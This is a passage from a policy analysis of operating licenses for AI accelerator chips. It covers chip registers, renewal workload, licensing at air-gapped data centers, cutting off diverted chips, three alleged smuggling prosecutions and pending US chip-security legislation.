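The manufacturers could supply the serial numbers, but their sales records often name the wrong company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip vendors may deliver to a server assembler, which builds the machines and ships them to someone else. A data center developer or outside investors may then own part of a cluster through a joint venture, a lender may hold the chips as collateral, and a cloud company may rent them to an AI developer. Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again.

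The issuer would have to make one of these parties responsible for each chip. The best choice is probably the company that runs the building, since it can load a license and let an inspector in, while the legal owner may exist only on paper.

The job is easier because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and presumably keep good inventories. The stock of chips is also young. If capacity doubles every nine months, an issuer that registered every new chip at the factory would cover half of it after nine months and three quarters after 18, without tracing any older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. For example, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced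 logic.

The remaining older chips owned by small companies would be the hardest to register, and some owners would have reasons not to report them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. A register built from sales records would list such chips under the last buyer who acknowledged having them.

### What the issuer learns

With a register and weekly renewals, the issuer would have a current record of who runs which chips and where. It could see a company start up a new cluster months before any announcement, or notice that a government site had stopped renewing its licenses. With cycle-based licenses, it could also estimate how heavily each owner uses its chips. A thief or hostile state that copied the register would learn where the world's AI data centers are.

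The objection is stronger if manufacturers run the scheme. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Google also develops AI models, so if it issued the licenses for those chips, it would learn how much computing a competitor was doing.

Petrie replies that owners would probably prefer occasional reporting to a mechanism that let regulators remotely monitor and control their chips. That is plausible, but it persuades only owners who expect one or the other. Owners who expect neither will compare licensing with the privacy they have now.

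A better reply is that a license requires little information. Petrie's license file has no information about the programs the chip runs, and he treats questions about purpose and location as optional. The issuer could also let the signing office see only a code for each owner, while another office kept the names and released one only when a chip turned up in the wrong place. This would protect a small laboratory's identity fairly well, but not that of a company with 100,000 chips, because few companies have that many.

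Some of the information is no longer private, since cloud companies can use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence to show auditors where their GPUs are. Still, a location shown during an audit reveals much less than a record that the issuer updates every week.

Leaving location out of the renewal would answer much of the objection, but the issuer would lose its quickest way to notice a smuggled chip.

### What software can settle and what needs a person

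At 20 million chips, weekly licensing means about 1.04 billion renewals a year, so software has to approve almost all of them. People are needed when something about the chip or its holder changes:

| Event | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Confirm that both parties agree and that the buyer is not on a list of barred companies | Whether an unfamiliar buyer is a front for someone else |
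| Repair or replacement | Retire the old chip's number when the manufacturer registers the new one | Whether a chip written off as broken may return to use under another owner |
| Bankruptcy | Keep renewing licenses at the same site | Who may take over the chips |
| New tenant in a rented cluster | Check the tenant's name against the lists | Whether the tenant is acting for a barred company |
| Disputed refusal | Correct a mistyped serial number | Whether the evidence supports the refusal |

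The register has to record repairs automatically because they are so common. FFTrainer gives a failure rate for most GPUs of one every 80,000 to 100,000 hours. At that rate, 20 million chips running around the clock would fail about 2 million times a year. If one failure in ten led to a replacement, the register would need to record about 500 to 600 replacements every day. An owner who falsely reported a chip as broken in order to smuggle it would gain little, because the chip would get no more licenses and would soon stop working.

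A bankruptcy is rarer but can involve thousands of chips at once. Lenders accept accelerators as collateral because they expect to be able to sell them, and unlicensed chips would be worth much less. If the issuer stopped renewing licenses when the owner went bankrupt, it would hurt the lenders and every tenant still using the cluster. Renewing for whoever buys the chips at auction would be worse, because a smuggler could bid. The issuer should probably keep renewing licenses at the existing site and approve a buyer before the chips move.

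Cloud companies may rent out chips by the hour, so tenants change too often for an issuer to approve each one. Export rules already push this work onto the companies. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) describes a January 2026 rule that allows case-by-case review of some exports to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to certify seven things, including that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers, that the recipient has rigorous procedures for knowing its customers, and that the exporter has listed remote users in certain countries. A reviewer can check the shipment limit with a spreadsheet but has to decide whether to believe the other two.

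### Whether a government agency could run it

The number of staff depends mostly on how often the software asks for help. Suppose each flagged renewal takes half an hour and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, which is enough for 3,200 cases. With 20 million chips on weekly licenses:

| Renewals flagged for review | Cases per year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.04 million | 325 |
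| 1 in 10,000 | 104,000 | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,400 | 3 or 4 |

The simulated radio checks rejected one in 1,000 honest replies. At that rate, an issuer that sent every failed radio check to a person would need hundreds of reviewers. Many flags would concern the same owner and the same mistake, so reviewers could handle them together, but reviewing a suspected front company could take weeks.

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides on export licenses. It has several hundred employees, whose work covers far more than AI chips, and had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2024. If 12 officers each visited two sites a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,200 visits a year and have no time for anything else. They could sample the large sites but not search for missing chips.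 Nvidia's planned inspections could fill part of the gap, though an inspector paid by the manufacturer has the conflict of interest that Petrie wanted to avoid.

Speed is a bigger problem than staff numbers. Under Executive Order 12981, the government has 90 days to decide on an export license application or refer it to the President, and Commerce shares applications with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. An operating license with a seven-day margin would lapse 83 days before that deadline, so the bureau could not handle renewals by extending its present procedure.

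A national licensing agency could plausibly run renewals as a separate service with 30 to 100 reviewers, if the software flagged no more than about one renewal in 10,000 and the manufacturers handled delivery. The reviewers would need the authority to decide within days, without consulting three other departments. An international issuer would need the same staff and would also have to settle whose rules the reviewers apply.

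### Appeals by refused owners

American export rules give an applicant 45 days to appeal a refusal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary must decide within a reasonable time, and the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. A company waiting to ship goods can tolerate this, but if a company's chips are already running, a refusal to renew their license would make them stop.

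Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 for an H100, so the cloud company with 10,000 chips has spent about $250 million on them. Spread over five years, that is about $137,000 a day, or $12 million over a 90-day appeal, not counting the idle building and the customers who leave.

The issuer could avoid this problem without giving smugglers a reason to appeal by renewing licenses one day at a time, on condition that the owner lets an inspector see the chips within the first few days. A smuggler whose chips are in another country could not meet this condition, and would gain only those few days plus any time left on the chips' existing licenses.

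An inspection settles only disputes about where the chips are. If the chips are where the owner says but the issuer objects to a tenant, someone other than the official who refused the renewal should weigh the evidence. A deadline for the appeal that is shorter than the renewal margin would let it finish before the chips stop. Otherwise, the daily renewals would have to continue until the decision.

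The issuer also has to decide how many chips to stop licensing when some go missing. If an inspector finds 40 of the 10,000 missing, the narrowest response is to stop licensing those 40. This does no further harm to an owner whose chips were stolen, but an owner who secretly sold them keeps the money and the use of the other 9,960. Stopping all 10,000 would deter such sales, but it would also ruin owners who were robbed, so fines and prosecution are a better way to punish illegal sales.

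## Licensing chips in disconnected data centers

A chip can check a license's signature without a network connection, so licensing can work at an air-gapped site if someone carries the licenses in. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, such sites would receive licenses on physical media and request renewals through people instead of a network. Licensing is much harder if the chip also has to send information out.

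### Who runs accelerators without a connection

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists military systems, industrial control and government installations where sovereignty is a concern. Commercial AI models already run in such places. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, and Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models.

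The customers of licensed network equipment give some idea of who else restricts connections. Cisco says the usual users of its on-premises license server are financial institutions, utilities, service providers and governments, whose security policies may forbid devices to contact the internet. Broadcom, which owns VMware, has a special license file for customers who are not allowed to send any data out. Broadcom's *VCF 9.0 Licensing* covers products including a package for running AI on Nvidia hardware.

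AI developers may eventually put far more chips behind an air gap than any of these users. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers are trying to improve their security with measures such as air-gapping. If licensing worked only online, these developers would have to choose between protecting their models with an air gap and keeping their chips licensed.

### A renewal by hand

Take an invented air-gapped site with 100,000 chips that use Petrie's firmware design. A renewal could go like this:

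1. The operator's software writes the identity numbers of the chips to a file.
2. A security officer checks the file, and an employee carries it out on a disk.
3. On a connected computer, the employee sends the file to the issuer by email or through a web portal.
4. The issuer checks the numbers and signs a license for each chip.
5. The employee downloads the licenses and carries them back, and the site scans the disk for malicious software.
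6. The operator's software loads the licenses, and each chip checks its own.

Software vendors already ask disconnected customers to do much the same. Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* tells them to generate a usage file, upload it from a computer with internet access and bring back a new license file, valid for up to 180 days. F5's *Licensing* describes a similar exchange for a security product, in which the customer carries a usage report out and a signed acknowledgement back. F5 also offers a script that automates the exchange from a workstation connected to both the internet and the isolated network, but a site with such a workstation is not fully air-gapped.

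After the first round of licensing, operators mostly don't need to carry data out of the data center to get new licenses. The chips' identity numbers don't change, and the issuer can tell from its records which license number each chip needs next. The issuer could send a disk of new licenses every week. At an assumed 200 bytes per license, 100,000 licenses take up 20 megabytes.

The site would still have to send data out when it replaced a chip or when the issuer wanted attestation that the chips had used their earlier licenses. Proving location is harder, because the timed checks described earlier need a reply within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how location checks could work with an air gap. An issuer would probably have to send inspectors instead.

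### Why security officers may object to nonces

Petrie's security blocks accept only a license that matches their current random nonces, so the nonces have to leave the site before the licenses can come in. At the 10 kilobytes per chip that Petrie estimates, each renewal for the whole site sends out

10 kilobytes × 100,000 chips = 1 gigabyte

Each 16-byte nonce comes back as a 64-byte signature, so about 4 gigabytes of licenses return. Both files fit on a cheap USB stick.

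The objection is that the outbound file could carry secrets, because a reviewer can't tell encrypted data from nonces, which also look random. A secretly altered chip could use pieces of encrypted data as its nonces, and renewals would still work, because the block would accept a license for whatever number it had sent. At 1 gigabyte a week, a model with 10 billion two-byte parameters could be sent out in 20 weeks. Petrie's security goals include preventing the blocks from secretly sending out data.

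American rules for classified systems show how much work one outbound file can involve:

- On SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret information, computers must by default be unable to write to removable media, and the official responsible for the system must approve each person who transfers data, according to STIG Viewer (2026), a website that republishes the department's security settings.
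- Defense Security Service's *DSS CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist* requires contractors to log the subject, type and size of every document they take off SIPRNet, who took it and which computer they used.
- DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), from the successor to that agency, lists only text, web pages and three image formats for files that leave a classified system under its review procedure.
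- *Trusted Download*, an older guide for contractors, requires a comprehensive review by someone who knows the material.

Writing the nonces out as text would satisfy the rule on formats, but it would take 2 billion characters, or about 670,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. A reviewer could not read that much text and would learn nothing from it.

As in the Roughtime protocol, the site could hash each chip's nonces into a single 32-byte value for the issuer to sign, which would shrink the weekly file to 3.2 megabytes. If a computer that the site trusts did the hashing, it would also scramble almost anything an altered chip had hidden in its nonces. Each block would have to limit how many nonces one signature may cover. Otherwise a dishonest operator could mix in nonces from smuggled chips undetected, because the issuer would see only the combined value.

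The other remedy is to make the nonces predictable. Petrie's blocks that combine a permanent block number with a license counter would suit air-gapped sites. If the issuer recorded the block numbers at the factory, it could calculate future nonces and sign licenses months ahead, so the site would not need to send anything out. The drawback is that each block needs antifuse memory for its counter.

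Random nonces also cause a problem if the power fails while the courier is away. The chips lose the nonces, so the licenses the courier brings back won't work, and the chips sit idle for another full trip. At the chip price used earlier, 100,000 idle chips cost about $1.4 million a day, so a three-day trip would cost more than $4 million.

### Ways to make fewer trips

Suppose the site keeps a seven-day renewal margin and wants four deliveries a year instead of 52. The issuer then has to authorize 91 days of running at a time. It can do this with one long license, with 13 weekly licenses delivered together, or with a sealed server on the site that signs licenses up to a limit. It could also exempt the site. The table shows how long all the chips could run after someone captured the site, and what a dishonest operator could do:

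| Arrangement | Deliveries a year | Longest running time after capture | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly licenses by courier | 52 | 14 days | Keep collecting licenses for chips already sold |
| 91-day licenses | 4 | 98 days | The same, with fewer chances for the issuer to refuse |
| 13 weekly licenses at once | 4 | 98 days | Sell each chip together with its unused licenses |
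| Sealed license server | 4 | 98 days, or indefinitely if the captor extracts its key | Have it sign for chips elsewhere, up to its limit |
| Exemption | None | Until the chips wear out | Sell chips that need no license |

Longer licenses weaken enforcement, as described earlier, and in Petrie's designs a power cut erases any time remaining on a license. A site that loses power halfway through a 91-day license loses about 45 days of operation, so it needs spare licenses, and each spare gives anyone who seizes the chips more time to run them.

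With 13 weekly licenses, a power cut wastes at most a week of authorization. An operator who sees that the site is about to be captured can also destroy the unused licenses and cut the power to clear the active ones from the chips. But license files are easy to move. Under the firmware design, a smuggler could sell a chip with 12 unused licenses, enough to run it for 84 days at the buyer's site. A chip sold partway through a 91-day license would arrive without one, because it loses the license when it is switched off for shipping.

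The issuer could remove much of this weakness by encrypting the 13 licenses it delivers for each chip and releasing a decryption key every week. A 128-bit key is 32 characters long, so someone could read it out over the telephone. A captor would receive no further keys, so the longest running time would fall back to 14 days. To cut off only some chips, the issuer would need a separate key for each group.

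Cisco's license reservation authorizes a device through a short exchange of codes. The device displays a request code, which an administrator enters on Cisco's website, and the website returns an authorization code for the device. The request code uses an alphabet chosen to keep people from confusing similar characters when they type it. Cisco's *Reserve Licenses* describes the feature as mostly for highly secure networks, and some devices leave the factory with the authorization code already installed. A reservation can be permanent, so the exchange may happen only once.

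To move a license to another device, the customer must first cancel it on the old one, which produces a confirmation code for Cisco. Before licensing a replacement chip, an issuer could ask for similar proof that the old chip had discarded its allowance. A broken chip could not provide this proof, so someone would have to inspect the chip or accept the operator's word.

### A license server inside the site

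Typing codes becomes tedious with many devices. Cisco recommends a license server at the site for more than about 30 devices, and staff can synchronize it with Cisco by transferring files manually. Nvidia's offline license server for virtual GPUs plays a similar role. Both vendors largely trust the customer who runs the server.

To license chips in a disconnected data center, the issuer would need an on-site server that its owner could not misuse. This could be a tamper-resistant device that signs licenses with its own private key. The issuer would sign a certificate that lists the device's public key, the chips it may license, and how much operation it may authorize in total. Each chip would check the certificate and then the license. A counter inside the device would subtract each license it signed from the total, and a courier from the issuer would bring a new certificate each quarter.

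This deals with both problems of random nonces, since the nonces never leave the building and the chips can get new licenses within minutes of a power cut. But anyone who captures the site also gets the server. If the server limited only the total operating time across all chips, the captor could run 10,000 of the 100,000 chips for ten times as long, about two and a half years, so the limit should apply to each chip separately.

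Limiting a license server to particular chips is difficult with security blocks, which have no identity numbers. The server could not tell whether a nonce came from a chip in the same data center or from a smuggled chip elsewhere whose nonces the operator had brought in. Someone who captured the server and extracted its private key could license any chip that accepted the server's certificate, anywhere in the world. With the firmware design, chips could enforce the list in the certificate, so a stolen key would be much less useful.

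The server's authority also has to expire, or the arrangement becomes an exemption from licensing. Broadcom's *Licensing VCF Operations 9.1 in Disconnected (Offline) Environments* describes an on-site appliance that has to stay in service as the licensing authority and report usage periodically. Broadcom says that if an ordinary customer sends no usage data for 180 days, the software treats the licenses as expired and administrators can't start new work.

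### Exemptions as a route for diversion

Broadcom makes an exception for approved customers who cannot send out registration or usage data. Their software does not enforce license expiry. The contract still requires them to stop using the product when the subscription ends, but Broadcom has to trust them to do so and loses some fees if they don't.

An exempt accelerator would be worth much more to a smuggler than a licensed one. If the manufacturer exempted chips by signing a firmware version without the license check, one leaked copy could unlock every chip whose ratchet allowed that version. Giving each exempt chip a very long-lasting license tied to its identity would be safer. But chips with security blocks lose their allowance at every restart, so the manufacturer might have to produce a separate model without the blocks.

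Exempting 1 percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in service from licensing would leave 200,000 chips unlicensed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled to China in all of 2024. A front company could pose as a defense contractor, or a ministry could order 20,000 chips and install 15,000. The secrecy that justified the exemption would hide the missing 5,000. Nobody has documented such a case, which is unsurprising because no licensing scheme exists, but smugglers already use false paperwork about who will receive the chips.

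Defenders of exemptions can reply that classified sites are among the hardest places to remove anything from. This is a good argument for chips already installed, but smugglers can divert chips on the way from the factory. Inspectors could detect this by counting chips and comparing serial numbers on arrival, without seeing any program or data. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, six include inspections on demand and five include tamper-proof cameras. A government can send its own cleared staff to inspect its contractors, but it is much less likely to admit a foreign inspector to a military data center.

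A stricter approach is to allow no exemptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to move their chips out of any facility that the authorities cannot secure or monitor. Owners would keep the chips and could still use them for permitted work. A bank could probably accept this, at some cost, but an army would have to move classified work into a building that outsiders monitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves negotiators to decide whether clusters outside the scheme should face extra oversight or a ban.

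O'Gara and colleagues presume that the rules would have to cover government and military chips too. Gomes proposes a compromise that replaces constant monitoring with periodic reauthorization and physical inspections, and compares it to nuclear safeguards. Encrypted licenses with weekly keys would suit this compromise well, since the site would send nothing out in a normal week. But they would not satisfy a government that refuses to let any outsider stop its chips.

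## Cutting off chips after they are found to have been diverted

An export control officer who learns that a rack of accelerators has reached a barred buyer can prosecute the seller, but the accelerators keep computing. CNAS and RAND proposed operating licenses largely to change that. A cutoff would go roughly like this:

1. Someone suspects a diversion, perhaps because of a failed location check, a tip from an employee or a payment from the wrong company.
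2. Investigators work out which chips are missing, and the issuer marks their identity numbers in its register.
3. The issuer signs no more licenses for those numbers.
4. The chips use up the licenses they already have and stop. With weekly licenses, a seven-day margin and three days of grace, this takes at most 17 days.

The identity numbers of diverted chips can be hard to find out. A purchase order lists servers, and a typical AI server holds eight accelerators, each with its own number. The issuer needs the number that the chip compares with its license, and usually only the manufacturer can link that number to a particular server and customer. Petrie's security blocks have no identity numbers, so the issuer could only refuse licenses to the customer, and the smuggler could apply through another customer.

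### Why a published list does not stop a chip

The issuer could publish a signed list of revoked chips, but a chip can act on the list only if its firmware receives and reads a copy. The smuggler controls everything that reaches the chip, and can load an old list or none at all. Phone networks can make a stolen handset much less useful by refusing to connect it, but an accelerator needs only power, cooling and data.

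A designer could make the chip stop unless it received a new revocation list every week. Each list would then act as a license for every chip not on it. The lists would be easy to issue, since one signature a week would cover all chips worldwide, and a list of 100,000 revoked chips, each identified by an eight-byte number, would take up only 800 kilobytes. But each list would also authorize every chip that the issuer had never registered. An issuer that signed lists months ahead for an air-gapped site could not add chips to them later.

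A published list is more useful to people, who could look up a chip's number before buying it used, repairing it or accepting it as collateral.

### Three alleged smuggling schemes

Three American prosecutions suggest when an issuer might have learned of a diversion. The table contains only allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

| | ALX Solutions | Earthmade Computer | Customer of a US server maker |
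|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged period | October 2022 to July 2025 | Shipments in 2023 and 2024; conspiracy until at least mid-August 2026 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Goods | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Servers worth over $300 million, with A100s, H100s and gaming GPUs | Servers worth about $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks |
| Alleged route to China | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia |
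| Charges | August 2025 | Arrest on 1 October 2026 | March 2026 |
| Time from first alleged shipments to charges | 34 months | 33 to 45 months | 14 to 26 months |

The last row is an upper limit on the delay before discovery, because investigators usually suspect a scheme well before they charge anyone.

ALX Solutions was a small company in El Monte, California. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, its founders set it up shortly after the United States began requiring export licenses for advanced chips. The supposed recipients in Singapore and Malaysia never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. A Reuters report carried by Devdiscourse, *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, adds that ALX bought more than 200 H100s between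 August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan.

If those H100s had needed weekly operating licenses, ALX or its supposed customers could have requested the licenses and emailed them to whoever had the chips. The issuer would have had no reason to refuse until someone noticed the payments or the shipments. If it had stopped issuing licenses when the police arrested the two founders, the chips would already have run for 13 to 24 months. The holder would have lost the remaining 60 to 78 percent of a five-year service life.

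That overstates the benefit, because accelerators are most valuable when they are new. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, an H100's share of it falls by three quarters in 18 months. Still, the holder would have lost the use of the chips, whereas the charges do not stop them from running today.

ALX also bought its chips inside the United States. A scheme that licensed only exported chips would have missed them if ALX had named an American customer instead. The issuer would therefore have to license domestic chips too, even though most of their owners are not suspected of diversion.

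In the second case, the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that the owner of Earthmade, the California server business, smuggled AI hardware using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. He did not need an export license to ship to Malaysia or Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers costing about $7.6 million in total. At eight GPUs per server, that is 216 chips. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterward a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

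The servers apparently went to Kuala Lumpur first, so a location check on arrival there might have found nothing wrong. Only a later check would have caught them. Satellites would not have helped, because Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum for reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s, roughly 46 times the size of this order. Licensing would also have missed part of the alleged shipments, because they included RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming GPUs and the CNAS plan covered only data center chips.

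### Fake servers for the inspectors

The third case involves a much larger customer and shows how an inspection can fail. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* identifies the server maker as Super Micro Computer, which the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name. One of Super Micro's co-founders is among the defendants and has pleaded not guilty.

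Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company pose as the servers' user, and that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. When the manufacturer audited the company in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded people removing serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to replicas.

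If renewal had required only an inspector's report that the right serial numbers were on the shelves, the issuer could have kept licensing chips that were already in China. An inspector can prevent this by disconnecting a server from outside networks, sending each chip a new nonce and checking that the chip signs it with its own private key. A replica does not have the key, and with the network disconnected it cannot relay the nonce to the real chip.

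The inspector does not have to test every server. If a fraction f of the servers are replicas and the inspector picks n at random from a large site, the chance of finding at least one replica is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If every server is a replica, one test is enough to find one. If 10 percent are replicas, 30 tests have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are, 30 tests have a 26 percent chance, and the inspector needs about 300 tests for a 95 percent chance.

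### What a renewal has to prove

A smuggler with convincing paperwork keeps receiving licenses until someone notices. How soon that happens depends mostly on what the holder must supply to renew:

| Condition for renewal | What a smuggler would need | When the issuer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity number | A front company that keeps asking | When investigators find the diversion some other way |
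| A signed statement from the owner | Someone willing to lie in writing | When the statement conflicts with other records |
| An inspection of serial numbers | Replicas and stickers | Perhaps never |
| An inspection that tests the chips | Real chips at the site on the day | At the next inspection |
| A timed location check | A relay near enough to pass | At the next renewal |

A signed statement with each renewal would give prosecutors more evidence and name a responsible person, even when the paperwork is already false. Weekly renewals for a chip diverted in August 2023 would have produced 104 false statements by August 2025. The threat of prosecution should worry an executive at a large server maker much more than a front man who plans to leave the country.

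Advance notice of an inspection gives smugglers time to bring real chips back or set up replicas. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues for inspections at random or very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring. Rehman has no legal background, but the warehouse in the Super Micro indictment illustrates the point well.

A location check, even an imprecise one, would probably have been the quickest way to catch the alleged diversions. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Shenzhen, and a relay over that distance adds about 25 milliseconds to a round trip. Rajaraman and colleagues found that checks over even ordinary 5G detected every simulated relay from 2,000 kilometers. If the servers diverted in mid-May 2025 had needed to pass such a check for every weekly renewal, they would have stopped working by about 1 June, two months before the manufacturer's audit.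 Diversion to a neighboring country would be much harder to detect this way.

The rules can also be broken without moving any chips. A barred company can rent accelerators in an approved data center over the internet. Those chips would pass every location check, so the issuer would still depend on the cloud company to screen its customers.

### Location checks without licenses

Regulators could require location checks without licenses. If location checks had shown the first ALX shipments in China in late 2022, investigators could have stopped the company from buying more chips, and its alleged scheme might have lasted weeks instead of almost three years. Against repeat smugglers, early detection probably prevents more harm than disabling chips already delivered. Unlike licenses, location checks alone also cannot interrupt an honest customer's work by mistake.

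Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026 as an option for customers, according to TecnoAndroid. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates a GPU's location partly from communication delays. As noted earlier, a GPU keeps working after its operator removes the software, so a diverted chip can stop reporting and still be used. Nvidia's planned tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds would not have covered ALX or Earthmade, which were resellers.

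Fleet Intelligence covers only about half a percent of the AI chips in service, so a GPU that sends no reports is still ordinary. If location checks are the only control, investigators have to find a chip that stops reporting. Under licensing, the chip also stops receiving license renewals, so the holder has to explain the missing reports to keep using it.

| | Location checks only | Licenses only | Licenses that require location checks |
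|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the diversion | Yes, if the chip keeps reporting | No | Yes |
| Chip already in China | Keeps running | Stops after someone else finds the diversion | Stops after its next failed renewal |
| Holder removes the reporting software | Investigators lose track of the chip | No effect | The chip stops |
| Honest customer's check fails | Questions from the manufacturer or regulator | No effect | A possible shutdown |

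### How much proof the issuer needs

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which can take years. An issuer that waited for one would keep renewing the chips' licenses for most of their useful lives. To cut the chips off sooner, it would have to act on weaker evidence.

A single failed location check is too weak. Suppose that 100,000 of 20 million chips are in the wrong country, and that a check catches 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags one honest chip in a thousand. The check flags

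100,000 × 0.99 = 99,000 diverted chips
19,900,000 × 0.001 = 19,900 honest chips

About one in six flagged chips has not been diverted. If only 10,000 chips are diverted, the same check flags 9,900 of them and 19,990 others, so two thirds of the flagged chips have not been diverted. The issuer would do better to repeat the check, then ask for an inspection, and stop renewing the license if the holder refuses or fails it. The renewal margin leaves about a week for these steps.

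Evidence against a company may not show which of its chips are missing. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian customer bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the only diversions they put a value on are $510 million worth over a few weeks in 2025. Refusing all the customer's renewals would be safe only if its whole business was a front.

Investigators may also want the issuer to keep renewing the licenses for a while, because a refusal warns the smuggler, who can then destroy records and change suppliers. While the chips keep running, their license requests may lead investigators to other members of the network. The issuer and the police would need to agree on how long to continue, because the smuggler gets more computing with each extra week.

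### Buyers who did not know

A hypothetical hospital group in Indonesia buys 64 used accelerators from a local broker. Two years earlier, a front company had obtained them with a false declaration. The hospitals paid a fair price and broke no rule that they knew of, but the license issuer now lists all 64 chips as diverted.

If the issuer cuts off the chips, the hospitals bear the loss and the front company keeps its profit. If the issuer always renews for buyers who say they did not know the chips were diverted, smugglers will sell through a broker so that the final buyer can say so. A reasonable compromise would be to renew for a buyer who could lawfully have bought the chips new, lets an inspector test them and names the seller. A buyer in a barred country could not qualify, however innocent, because the export rules are meant to keep the chips out of that country.

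Buyers could protect themselves if the issuer let anyone look up a chip's status and required both parties to register a sale before payment. The buyer should have the chip sign a nonce to prove its identity, since a dishonest seller could attach the sticker from a chip with a clean record. Once such a service existed, a buyer who had not used it would have a much weaker claim to license renewal. Used accelerators without a registered history would probably sell for less, which would reduce smugglers' earnings.

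### Chips wrongly reported missing

Some reports of diversion will be mistaken. A clerk may scan the wrong shelf, or a technician may move a board to another server without updating the inventory. Others will be dishonest. A seller in a payment dispute could report the chips stolen to pressure the buyer, and a competitor could send an anonymous tip just before a product launch.

The issuer can limit the damage from mistaken reports by checking a reported chip before cutting it off. If the chip passes a location check at its registered site, the report is probably a mistake. If the chip fails the check or does not respond, letting its license lapse does little harm, as long as an honest holder can restore the license by presenting the chip for inspection. For example, a chip stored in a warehouse cannot respond, so the issuer should allow a chip that was reported missing to return to service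 after an inspection. The need to reverse a lapse is another argument against permanent locks.

### What American measures require

As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the Commerce Department had adopted, or was about to adopt, a measure requiring anyone to disable a diverted chip. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

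| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defense bill | Exported advanced chips must have a mechanism that can verify diversion |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defense bill | Blocks sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | Cleared for the defense bill | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment |
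| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House | Lets Commerce require licenses for remote use of controlled chips |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate | Pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected |
| Commerce rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Requires export licenses for some data centers that serve Chinese companies |

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) notes that the Commerce rule can apply to chips already installed if the operator starts supplying significant computing power to a company based in China. The chips would keep running without the license. The whistleblower bill could help an issuer find diverted chips, but Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the government would have up to 60 days to open an investigation after a credible tip. A weekly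 license could be renewed eight times in that time.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to operating licenses. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets the Commerce Secretary waive some provisions that would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. People often describe the Act as a stricter location tracking law, and the House committee on China said that it requires location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

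That version sets these duties and powers for Commerce:

- Within one year of enactment, it must require exported chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.
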